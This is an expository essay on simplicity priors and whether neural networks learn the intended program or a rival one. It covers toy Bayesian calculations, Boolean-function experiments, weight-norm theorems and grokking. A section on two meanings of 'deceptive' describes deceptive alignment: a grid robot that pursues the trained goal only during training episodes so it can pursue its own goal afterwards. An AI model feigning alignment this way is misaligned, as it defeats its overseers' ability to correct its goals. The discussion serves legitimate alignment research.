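# Simplicity priors and whether a neural network learns the intended program

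## How a training set leaves several programs to choose from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), compares the network's outputs on example inputs with the outputs the designers want, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest case, the target is a fixed function, so each input has one right output that doesn't change during training. Even then, the training set contains only a finite list of inputs with their outputs, and it doesn't constrain what the network does with any other input.

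Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning process to end up with some patterns rather than others that fit the same data. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who records how energetic they feel over a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. Between the measurements, the lines approximate the person's energy fairly well, and more measurements would improve them. Far outside the measurements, the graph shows the person's energy falling forever. More data won't fix this because the problem is the rule for drawing the curve.

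We can think of a trained network as a program that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read. The intended implementation is the program the designers want the network to learn, which also behaves well on inputs outside the training set. A rival implementation fits the training data equally well but behaves differently on other inputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward in every training maze, but they lead the agent to different places in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects.

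In a subtler example from the same authors, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward when the lamp is on. A careful observer could work out that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button, because it arrives only after the delay. But training selects on behaviour, and an agent that maximises button presses behaves just like one that maximises lamplight. So training may fail to separate the right goal from the wrong one even when the training environment contains enough information to tell them apart.

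### A toy case in numbers

Three switches, a, b and c, are each on (1) or off (0). The designers want a program that computes the majority vote, which is 1 when at least two switches are on. The training set covers six of the eight possible inputs, all except 011 and 100 (written in the order a, b, c). On those six inputs the majority always agrees with switch a, so a program that just copies a also gets a perfect training score. Each of the two missing inputs could have an output of 0 or 1, so four functions fit the data.

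The number of functions that fit a training set grows very quickly with the number of inputs left out of it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions of seven binary variables. Those variables have 128 possible combinations of values, so a training set of 64 combinations leaves 2^64 functions that fit it perfectly, about 2 × 10^19. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

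Bayes' rule gives a way to reason about the choice. The prior is the weight a learning process gives each program before it sees data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed training outputs if that program were the right one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the weights sum to one gives the posterior, the weight after seeing the data. When the labels contain no errors, the likelihood is 1 for a program that reproduces every training output and 0 for any other. Mingard and colleagues point out that all differences in posterior weight among the functions that fit therefore come from the prior.

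A simplicity prior ties the weight to description length, the number of bits needed to write the program down in a given language. Each extra bit halves the weight. For a program p of length ℓ(p) and a training set S,

$$P(p \mid S) \;\propto\; P(S \mid p)\cdot 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The factor of one half per bit comes from treating each bit of a program as a fair coin flip. The chance of producing a particular program of length ℓ is then 2^-ℓ.

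Suppose "copy a" takes 4 bits to express in some language, the majority vote takes 7, and each of the two other functions takes 9. These lengths are made up, and the calculation treats the four programs as the only candidates.

| Program | Output on 011 | Output on 100 | Length in bits | Posterior after six examples | Posterior after adding 100 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy a | 0 | 1 | 4 | 84.2% | 0% |
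| majority of a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10.5% | 80% |
| a and (b or c) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.6% | 20% |
| a or (b and c) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.6% | 0% |

After six examples, the odds favor "copy a" over the majority vote by 8 to 1, because it is 3 bits shorter and 2^3 = 8. One more example, the input 100 with the correct output 0, rules out "copy a". Only examples on which the two programs differ can change the odds, so a thousand more copies of the original six, which both programs get right, would have had no effect.

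With unreliable labels, the reversal takes a little more work. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a program that misses an example loses a factor of 9 against one that gets it right, and the odds go from 8:1 to 8:9, just barely reversed. If the chance is 20% the factor is only 4, so "copy a" still leads by 2 to 1 after one miss and falls behind after the next. In general the log of the odds between two programs A and B is a sum:

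$$\log_2 \frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)} = \big[\ell(B)-\ell(A)\big] + \log_2\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}$$

The bracket is fixed, while the likelihood term can grow with every example. A program with a handicap of 9,000 bits that fits each example better by 0.01 bits on average catches up after 900,000 examples. Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, warns that if the labels contain mistakes that a rival reproduces and the intended program does not, even a small advantage in fit will decide the outcome in a large enough dataset. More data favours the intended program only if the labels are right on the inputs where the programs differ.

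### Short in which language?

The length of the shortest program that computes a given function or string is its Kolmogorov complexity. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in 1964, with a prior that covers every program a universal computer can run. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that this prior doesn't remove the need to choose a bias, though it seems to. The prior is incomputable, so any method that can be run loses the guarantee that made the theory attractive. Simplicity is also always relative to some way of describing things.

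The usual reply to the point about languages is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of language matters. Any universal language can emulate any other, so switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. This constant is negligible for very long strings, but it may decide which of two particular programs is shorter. Sterkenburg notes that the gap between two languages on a given sequence can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen. In the toy case, a language with a short command for majority votes and a long way of naming single switches could give the majority vote 4 bits and "copy a" 7. The odds on the same six examples would then reverse, favoring the majority vote 8 to 1.

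### What a component costs when the rest is already paid for

Large programs share parts, and this changes the accounting. The conditional description length of a component B given a component A, written ℓ(B | A), is the number of extra bits needed to specify B when A is already there and B can make use of it. The total for both is

$$\ell(A, B) = \ell(A) + \ell(B \mid A)$$

Suppose a delivery program stores a street map of 1,000,000 bits because it needs one to plan routes. Its designers also want it to name the street north of any address, and they train it on 50 addresses. A routine that reads the answer off the map adds 40 bits. A table of the 50 answers adds 500 bits and doesn't cover any other address. As a standalone program, the routine would have to include the map, so it would take 1,000,040 bits and the table only 500. Inside the delivery program, the routine is 460 bits shorter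 than the table, so a simplicity prior favors it by odds of 2^460 to 1. The prior favors the intended program here only because route planning already requires the map.

Sharing parts between programs can also favor the unintended one. Christiano considers a network with a world model, which represents what is happening in the world, and a small "head" that turns the world model's contents into answers. For illustration, he gives the world model a size of a trillion bits. He supposes that an honest head takes 10,000 bits, while one that predicts what a person would say takes 1,000 because the world model already represents people. Both programs use the same world model, so its trillion bits cancel when they are compared. The remaining difference of 9,000 bits is less than one part in a hundred million of the total, but it still gives odds of 2^9000 to 1 in favor of the predictor.

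The 9,000-bit figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the programming language used for the count. Nine thousand bits is a little over a kilobyte, and an interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes more than that, so the choice of language alone could outweigh the difference. Taking the count seriously requires assuming that the language used is close to whatever "language" the network's architecture and training amount to.

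### Penalties on time and on gates

A speed prior gives a program less weight the more steps it takes to run, and usually also penalises its length. A circuit prior treats the program as a circuit of logic gates and gives it less weight the more gates it has. Some versions also penalise the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, or penalise depth instead of the number of gates. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, calls both "speed priors", which a commenter on the essay found nonstandard. The commenter has a point, since the number of gates is itself a kind of description length, as Hubinger also says. For the same reason, a circuit prior can be used alone, whereas a prior based only on running time on a Turing machine cannot, because without some penalty on length the weights do not add up to a probability distribution.

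These priors can rank the same candidates differently. With two-input AND and OR gates, "copy a" needs no gates, "a and (b or c)" needs two, and the majority vote needs four. Suppose each gate halves a program's weight. The example 100 → 0 rules out "copy a" as before, and "a and (b or c)" then leads the majority vote by 4 to 1. With the made-up lengths in the table, the majority vote led by 4 to 1 instead. Under the gate-count prior, the majority vote, which is the intended program, takes the lead only when the last example, 011 → 1, rules out "a and (b or c)".

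Hubinger gives the example of a learner that has to model spheres bouncing in a box, where most spheres in the training data collide only with their near neighbours. The shortest program applies one collision rule to every pair. A faster program checks only neighbouring pairs, which saves a lot of computation during training but fails once the spheres start to mix. A large enough penalty on computation time produces a lookup table that stores the training answers and doesn't generalise at all. A useful speed prior therefore also needs to favour simplicity by a fair amount, and someone has to set that amount correctly.

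### Two meanings of "deceptive"

A deceptive implementation is a program that competes with the intended one and misleads people on inputs outside the training set. In the literature, "deceptive" refers to two different kinds of program.

One program that can fit the training set is a question answerer that predicts what people would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on getting a model to report what it knows, compares two worlds that produce identical observations. The diamond is still on its pedestal in the first world and gone in the second. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a program that predicts human answers says "yes" in both worlds, because a person who saw the observations would. An honest program says "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. The human predictor need not be trying to mislead anyone, or have any aim at all. It computes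 the wrong function, so it gives wrong answers wherever people would be mistaken.

The other program is an agent that has its own goal and pretends to have the goal it is being trained for. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for going to corner A, but its actual goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes count as training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training replaces its goal with A. A robot that knows all this reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A in both training episodes and then switches.

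The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) uses "instrumental policy" for any model that games the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Christiano calls this closely related to deceptive alignment, but says he often has in mind models that game the loss for its own sake and not to gain influence.

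Still, the human predictor and the feigning agent are worth distinguishing, because data bear on them differently. A training example that would fool people but carries the correct label counts against the human predictor, just as 100 → 0 counted against "copy a", though such examples may be hard to find. No example of this sort counts against a competent feigning agent, since it produces the wanted output on every input that it takes to be part of training. Its likelihood stays equal to that of the intended program however much data arrives, so only the prior can favor one over the other. The two also differ in complexity, since a human predictor needs a model of people, while a feigning agent needs a goal, an understanding of its own training, and the reasoning that connects them.

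### The prior is a model of training

Bayes' rule describes an ideal learner that weighs all programs at once, whereas SGD adjusts a single set of weights step by step and never counts bits. A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that "spending bits" makes sense if one draws programs at random until one fits, but gradient descent doesn't work that way. Hubinger and colleagues raise a related worry about reachability. Local search may never find even a short program that scores very well if every path to it runs through programs that score badly.

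Some results partly connect simplicity priors over programs to neural networks. Mingard and colleagues define a network's prior without mentioning programs, as the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a given function, also called the function's parameter volume. Earlier work they cite and their own check on the seven-input functions suggest that SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayes' rule predicts from this prior. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the minimum norm of a network's weights (a measure of their overall size) with Kolmogorov complexity, and cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates weight norm to circuit size. A result about the minimum norm does not by itself show that training reaches it.

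Others doubt that networks are well described in terms of programs. The commenter on Hubinger's essay thought that priors over programs, whether they penalise length or time, are almost always a poor guide to large randomly initialised networks, and that likelihood under the initial distribution of weights matters most. Sterkenburg finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating the bias they measured as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior. Any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so once a network has been trained, one can always find a language in which the program it learned was the simplest.

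A claim that "the simplicity prior favours" some program is meaningful only if the measure of simplicity is chosen in advance and the prediction can fail. To test such a claim, one chooses the measure, works out which candidate program it favours, trains the network, and checks its outputs on inputs where the candidates differ. This is fairly easy for a network with seven binary inputs, because a short table of its 128 outputs shows exactly which function it has learned, but nobody can do it directly for a question answerer with a trillion-bit world model.

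## What random networks favour among Boolean functions

There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) Boolean functions of seven inputs, one for each way of filling a table of 128 outputs with zeros and ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, the journal version of their preprint), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured how an untrained network's prior is distributed over these functions, then checked whether the prior predicts which functions training finds.

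### Measuring the prior by drawing weights at random

Their network has ten layers of 40 units and can express every one of these functions. They drew all its weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, ran it on all 128 inputs, rounded each output to 0 or 1, and recorded the resulting string. They did this 10^8 times. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, which is the same thing as its parameter volume:

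$$P(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[\text{weights } \theta \text{ compute } f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here p(θ) is the distribution of the initial weights, and the bracketed term is 1 when the network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise.

The functions' probabilities vary over roughly 38 orders of magnitude. Most of that range has to be an estimate, since 10^8 draws are too few to directly measure a probability much below 10^-8. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and the 10^8 draws would almost certainly all be different.

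The likely functions are the simple ones. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, Mingard and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression. It goes through the string from left to right and counts how often a new pattern turns up. A string of 128 zeros scores very low and a string of coin flips scores high. Writing K̃(f) for this score, the prior obeys a bound of the form

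$$P(f)\;\lesssim\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where a and b are constants. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability a function can have. The bound says nothing about the minimum, so a particular simple function can still be rare, and two functions of equal complexity can have quite different probabilities. That matters for the choice between an intended program and its rival, because the bound alone doesn't settle it even when one of them is a few bits simpler.

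### How strong the bias has to be

Each simple function is likely, but there are far more complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each of them has a prior probability proportional to 2^(-αK), their total probability is

$$P(K)\;\propto\;2^{K}\cdot 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

At α = 1 the two trends cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. At α = 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20, even though each simple function is 2^90 times as likely as each complex one. If we counted functions without weighting them by probability, we would conclude that networks never generalise, so arguments that count programs of different kinds, such as the counting argument about pretended goals, also need to account for the weights.

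Mingard and colleagues could vary the strength of the bias because their network used the tanh function, which squashes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1. Increasing the spread of the initial weights pushes such a network from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. (With ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the spread hardly affects the bias.) When the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, P(K) is nearly flat. At 8, well into the chaotic regime, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor, so random networks nearly always compute something complex.

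They trained both versions to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64. The version with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. This is expected, because no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible targets.

The function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically found a more complex one. So the bias that makes networks generalise also causes the failure in the toy case, where the network learns "copy a" instead of the majority vote. If a function simpler than the target also fits the training set, a network of the usual kind tends to find the simpler one.

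### Predicting trained networks from the prior

A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits a random training set of m examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets of that size, Bayes' rule then gives approximately

$$\langle P(f\mid S)\rangle_m\;\approx\;\frac{P(f)\,\big(1-\epsilon(f)\big)^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m}$$

A rival that is wrong on 16 of the 128 inputs has a likelihood of about (7/8)^64, or 0.0002, with 64 training examples. This is a penalty of 12 bits. If each bit of complexity halves the prior, the rival has to be about 12 bits simpler than the target to be equally probable. Doubling the training set doubles the penalty.

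Nobody can evaluate this formula for 10^38 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity. For each level K, they averaged the likelihood over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied that average by the measured P(K). They compared this prediction with the functions that a variant of SGD found in 1,000 runs with different initial weights and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for three targets, several sizes of training set, and both strengths of bias. Using one or fifty functions per level instead of five changed little.

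This is good evidence that the prior matters, but only at the level of complexity classes. The comparison groups functions by complexity, so it can't show which of two equally complex functions training prefers. A separate check goes somewhat further. With a squared-error loss, the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network can be calculated exactly, and it closely matched the results of SGD on the small network.

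The full calculation is infeasible for images, so Mingard and colleagues could only show the same pattern on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). A wider spread of initial weights and more layers each made the networks generalise worse. The gap between strongly and weakly biased networks shrank when they corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels to make the target more complex. They present these results as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, but think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the optimiser adds.

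### Which kind of simplicity

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures repetition in a table of outputs. Program length can be very different, since a short pseudorandom generator can fill a long table with bits that show almost no repetition. Running time and gate count differ from both. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results. This makes the finding more robust, but it also leaves unclear which kind of simplicity the network favours. To find out, one would need to test functions that are simple by one measure and complex by another.

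Dependence on the language is a serious problem for functions this small. A table of 128 bits can always be written in little more than 128 bits, but the constant in the invariance theorem can easily be thousands of bits, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how much a change of language can reorder the functions by complexity. It doesn't guarantee agreement in the long run either. Sterkenburg points out that the complexities per symbol under two fixed universal languages converge as a sequence grows, but the corresponding universal priors need not converge on the same predictions for every sequence.

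*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) criticises simplicity explanations of deep learning in general. Classical learning theory connects simplicity to generalisation through a theorem about whole classes of models. If a class isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data, the training error of a model in it is a good guide to that model's error on new data. The theorem also holds for a small class whose models are all complicated. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties this to good generalisation. They think there is a substantive assumption hidden behind the word "simplicity" that nobody has argued for.

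The objection weakens what people infer from the measured prior more than the measurement itself. P(f) is a property of an architecture and a distribution of weights, and measuring it requires no choice of language. It would predict the outcome of training just as well if nobody called the likely functions simple. But concluding that a network will learn the intended program also requires assuming that the program is simple in the same sense. The experiments with complex targets show what happens when that assumption is false.

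The architecture also partly determines what counts as simple. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for new activation functions, which each unit applies to its input. They repeatedly trained networks, adjusting the activation function between runs to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the search gained almost nothing over ReLU. When the same networks had to output the class as a number (a regression task), the new functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, meaning that their output varied more along straight lines between data points. On 16 datasets of tabular data, where ordinary networks often lose to decision trees, the new functions closed the gap.

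Teney and colleagues also found that in shortcut learning, where several features of an image predict the label, the choice of activation function influences which features the network learns. A designer can therefore change which of two rival features a network learns by changing the activation function alone, with the same training data.

### What a small weight norm buys

Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so that among networks with the same training error the method prefers those with smaller weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves what this preference amounts to for one type of network. The network is a looped transformer: it applies the same block of computation again and again and adds one position to its working memory at each step until it halts. Its weights have constant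 precision, which means that each is a multiple of a fixed number δ and cannot exceed a fixed size. The theorem says that

$$\min_{\theta\,:\,F_\theta=f}\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}\qquad\text{as } K(f)\to\infty$$

The left side is the smallest weight norm of any such network that computes f, where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. K(f) is the true Kolmogorov complexity of f, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

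The proof relates program length to the number of non-zero weights. One can turn a network with N non-zero weights into a program by listing them. Each weight's value takes a constant number of bits and its position takes about log₂ N bits, so the program is about N log₂ N bits long. Conversely, a network can store a program in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large, mostly empty matrix. Each position encodes about log₂ n bits of an n-bit program, so the matrix needs about n / log₂ n non-zero entries. A small circuit reads the matrix, and the rest of the network runs the program.

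The formula is only accurate for enormous programs. For a program of 2^20 (about a million) bits, it gives roughly 52,000 non-zero entries, but the matrix in Musat's proof needs about 390,000 because the correction terms are still large. Even for a program of a trillion bits, an error of one part in log₂ K would be 2.5%, or 25 billion bits. The theorem is therefore too imprecise to be used to choose between two answering heads that differ by 9,000 bits, as in Christiano's example.

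Musat shows that minimising training error plus a penalty on the norm compresses the data about as well as the best single program under a prior of 2^(-K(f)), if the penalty has the right strength for the complexity of the task. But this holds only if training reaches the global optimum, the best of all possible weight settings.

Musat's partial results on the full posterior are negative. Suppose one draws every weight of a looped transformer independently and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights goes to infinity, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network fails to produce any output. Neither case seems to give each short program a decent share of the probability, although Musat leaves open whether the first might still induce a sensible prior over programs. One can't simply build the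 theorem into a prior either, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and a penalty that grows only as K / log K is too weak to keep their total prior weight finite.

Jacot (2025) reached a different measure of simplicity from the same starting point. According to Musat's summary, the result concerns ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to what the previous layers computed. For any real-valued function, the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates it gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm of a ResNet that approximates it.

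Program length and circuit size can differ widely, as they do for parity. The parity of a string is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones. A program can compute it with a loop of a few instructions, so the description for 1,000 bits is hardly longer than for 10. A circuit of two-input XOR gates needs 999 gates for 1,000 bits and 9 for 10. The looped transformer can use the same weights in every round, so its norm doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but an ordinary network needs new weights for each step. Weight decay therefore favours short programs in the looped transformer and small circuits in the ordinary network.

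### Fixed size and fixed running time

Programs differ in length and running time, but a given network has the same number of weights whatever their values, and an ordinary network passes every input through the same layers. So it isn't obvious how a prior that penalizes extra bits or extra steps would distinguish one setting of the weights from another. This would be one reason to share the doubts of the commenter on Hubinger's essay about applying such priors to large networks.

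Jacot's result answers the part of the objection about size. A weight of zero does nothing, so a large network can contain a small circuit, and the norm then reflects the size of that circuit. The result leaves the part about running time mostly unanswered, since no setting of the weights makes the network run longer. A slow algorithm has to fit into the available layers, where it takes up more gates. For ordinary networks, the objection therefore counts against priors on program length, but much less against the circuit prior.

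Musat's theorem avoids the objection by using a different network, a looped transformer that runs until it halts and whose memory grows. The minimum in the theorem is taken over networks of every width. The result holds only for architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. Transformers that write intermediate text before answering can also do this in theory, so the objection is probably weaker for them. But the negative results about random weights were also derived by letting network size grow without limit. Nobody has yet shown that a realistic distribution of weights, in a network that can run any program, makes longer programs less probable.

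The results of the seven-input experiments hold whether or not this objection is correct. The experiments used one network of fixed size and running time and still found an exponential bias, because they measured the complexity of the function rather than the network. The objection applies when someone extrapolates from such results to a count of bits inside a much larger model.

### Whether gradient training follows the prior

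Mingard and colleagues rely partly on earlier work in which SGD and random sampling produced similar functions. If that held in general, training would be little more than an efficient way to draw a random network that fits the data. A version of this idea, known as the volume hypothesis, is that the weight settings that generalise well take up most of the volume of all settings with zero training error.

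A function that fills a larger share of parameter space should take fewer examples to learn. Suppose we draw networks at random until one fits the training set, and each draw computes the target function with probability p, the target's parameter volume. On average we need at most 1/p draws, so we are in effect choosing among 1/p candidates, and the number of examples needed grows with log(1/p). Learning a target with a volume of 2^-30 therefore takes about as many examples as picking one function from a list of 2^30, however many weights the network has.

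*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two experiments that seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, and found that these networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes with methods from molecular dynamics and found that, in many models, most of the low-error volume consisted of networks that generalised at least as well as ones trained with highly tuned SGD. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues far more, so Pakman and colleagues set out to test training-set sizes in between.

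Drawing weights at random is impractical at these sizes, because a network that guesses among ten classes gets 30 images right with a probability of 10^-30. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, on small image classifiers whose weights can only be −1 or +1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to accept a move into a combination it estimates to be rare, and after each step it raises the estimate for the combination it is in. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Some runs took more than three weeks.

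Among networks with zero training error, the volume peaks sharply around one test accuracy, so a network drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. In the results below, GD is gradient descent on the whole training set at once, SGD uses small batches, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures. The accuracies in percent for the smallest of the three networks were as follows.

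| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: GD | MNIST: SGD | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: GD | Fashion-MNIST: SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow, and Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the two earlier findings. That seems plausible, but at 600 images gradient training still leads by 5 to 14 percentage points across all three networks and both datasets. For the deeper network on MNIST, its lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones. At least at these sizes, gradient training finds better networks than is typical, so it adds a bias of its own.

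The phrase "volume hypothesis" has a second use. Pakman and colleagues note that Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the probability of sampling a trained neural network at random*, focus on the volume of regions with low training error, whereas they themselves compare good and bad generalisation among networks that all fit the training set. They doubt that volume explains much by itself, because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data. They would rather treat volume as a consequence of simplicity bias.

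Training can also erase part of the prior it starts from. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 different scales and measured how the scale affected final test accuracy. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from about 85% at the smallest scale to under 59% at the largest, although every run fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the spread in accuracy essentially unchanged. With Adam and two related optimisers, the spread was only 4 to 5 points. With well-tuned SGD, including a high learning rate and weight decay, it was zero.

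This limits what we can conclude from the chaotic-regime experiments. Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias by widening the initial weights, and the effect survived training in their set-up, but much of it might not survive the training recipes that practitioners use. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the weights, however, so their result doesn't show that training erases the bias built into the architecture. Weight decay was among the most effective ways to remove the dependence on scale, so for networks trained with it, the theorems about small norms are more relevant than the distribution of initial weights.

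### When the true function is hard to reach

Parity is a good test because it is simple to describe but hard to learn. In k-parity, the input has d bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of k bits contains an odd number of ones. A learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits still predicts no better than chance, so partial solutions barely reduce the error and give gradient descent little to follow.

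Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks of fully connected layers) on such functions, with half of the input bits relevant. At d = 16 there are 65,536 possible inputs, and both kinds of network learned the function perfectly from 8,000 examples. Any simplicity prior would predict this, because specifying which 8 of the 16 input bits matter takes about 14 bits, while storing the labels takes 8,000.

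At d = 22, naming the relevant inputs takes about 19 bits, so the rule is barely longer, and its circuit needs only three more XOR gates. Yet a transformer trained on 24,000 examples reached 90% accuracy on the training set and 60% on new inputs, so it had mostly memorised. With ten times as many examples and training steps, it reached 77% on the training set and 70% on new inputs. Neither program length nor circuit size explains a failure this large. It looks more like the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised, where a short program exists but local search doesn't find it.

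More data can make this worse. With a fixed number of training steps, the transformers did best with 8,000 examples. When every example was new, they failed at d = 12 and above, even on the training distribution, so the cause was slow optimisation rather than overfitting. The MLPs improved steadily with more data and learned d = 22 from 80,000 examples.

The comparison reversed when Paren flipped some of the labels at random. The MLPs often memorised the errors, while the transformers were more likely to learn the underlying parity function. A strong simplicity bias helps here because the noise has no short description. But Peters and colleagues (2026), whose work Paren summarises, showed that the bias of transformers is so extreme that one can construct datasets on which they fail to learn from noisy examples.

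The toy case with unreliable labels suggests how this could happen. A simpler function that agrees with the true one on most inputs can remain more probable for a long time if the prior favours it strongly enough.

One of Paren's experiments tested whether networks learn a true rule when easier rules also partly predict the label. Each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training set, but they mostly failed to use the reliable parity once it covered 10 bits or more (14 or more when the short parities covered only 2 bits). If the errors of the five short parities are independent, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time, so the networks must have memorised much of the rest.

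When Paren replaced the fixed training set with an endless supply of new examples, which made memorising impossible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs and used different learning rates and regularisation.

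## When a network trained on modular addition stops memorising

In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches the modulus, as on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. With the modulus 113, there are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

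One program that fits the training pairs stores their answers in a table. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 26,000 bits. It has no answers for the other 8,900 pairs. The intended program adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113, which most programming languages can express in one short line. A simplicity prior based on any such language would favour the intended program by thousands of bits.

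The network nevertheless learns the table first. It soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that, after grokking, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number rotates it by a whole number of turns and returns it to the same point, so the network needs no extra step to take the remainder.

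1. The first layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

3. For each possible answer c, the output layer rotates back by c:

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

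4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The angle at the right answer is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network in the main experiment uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and each gives near-maximum scores to different wrong answers. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

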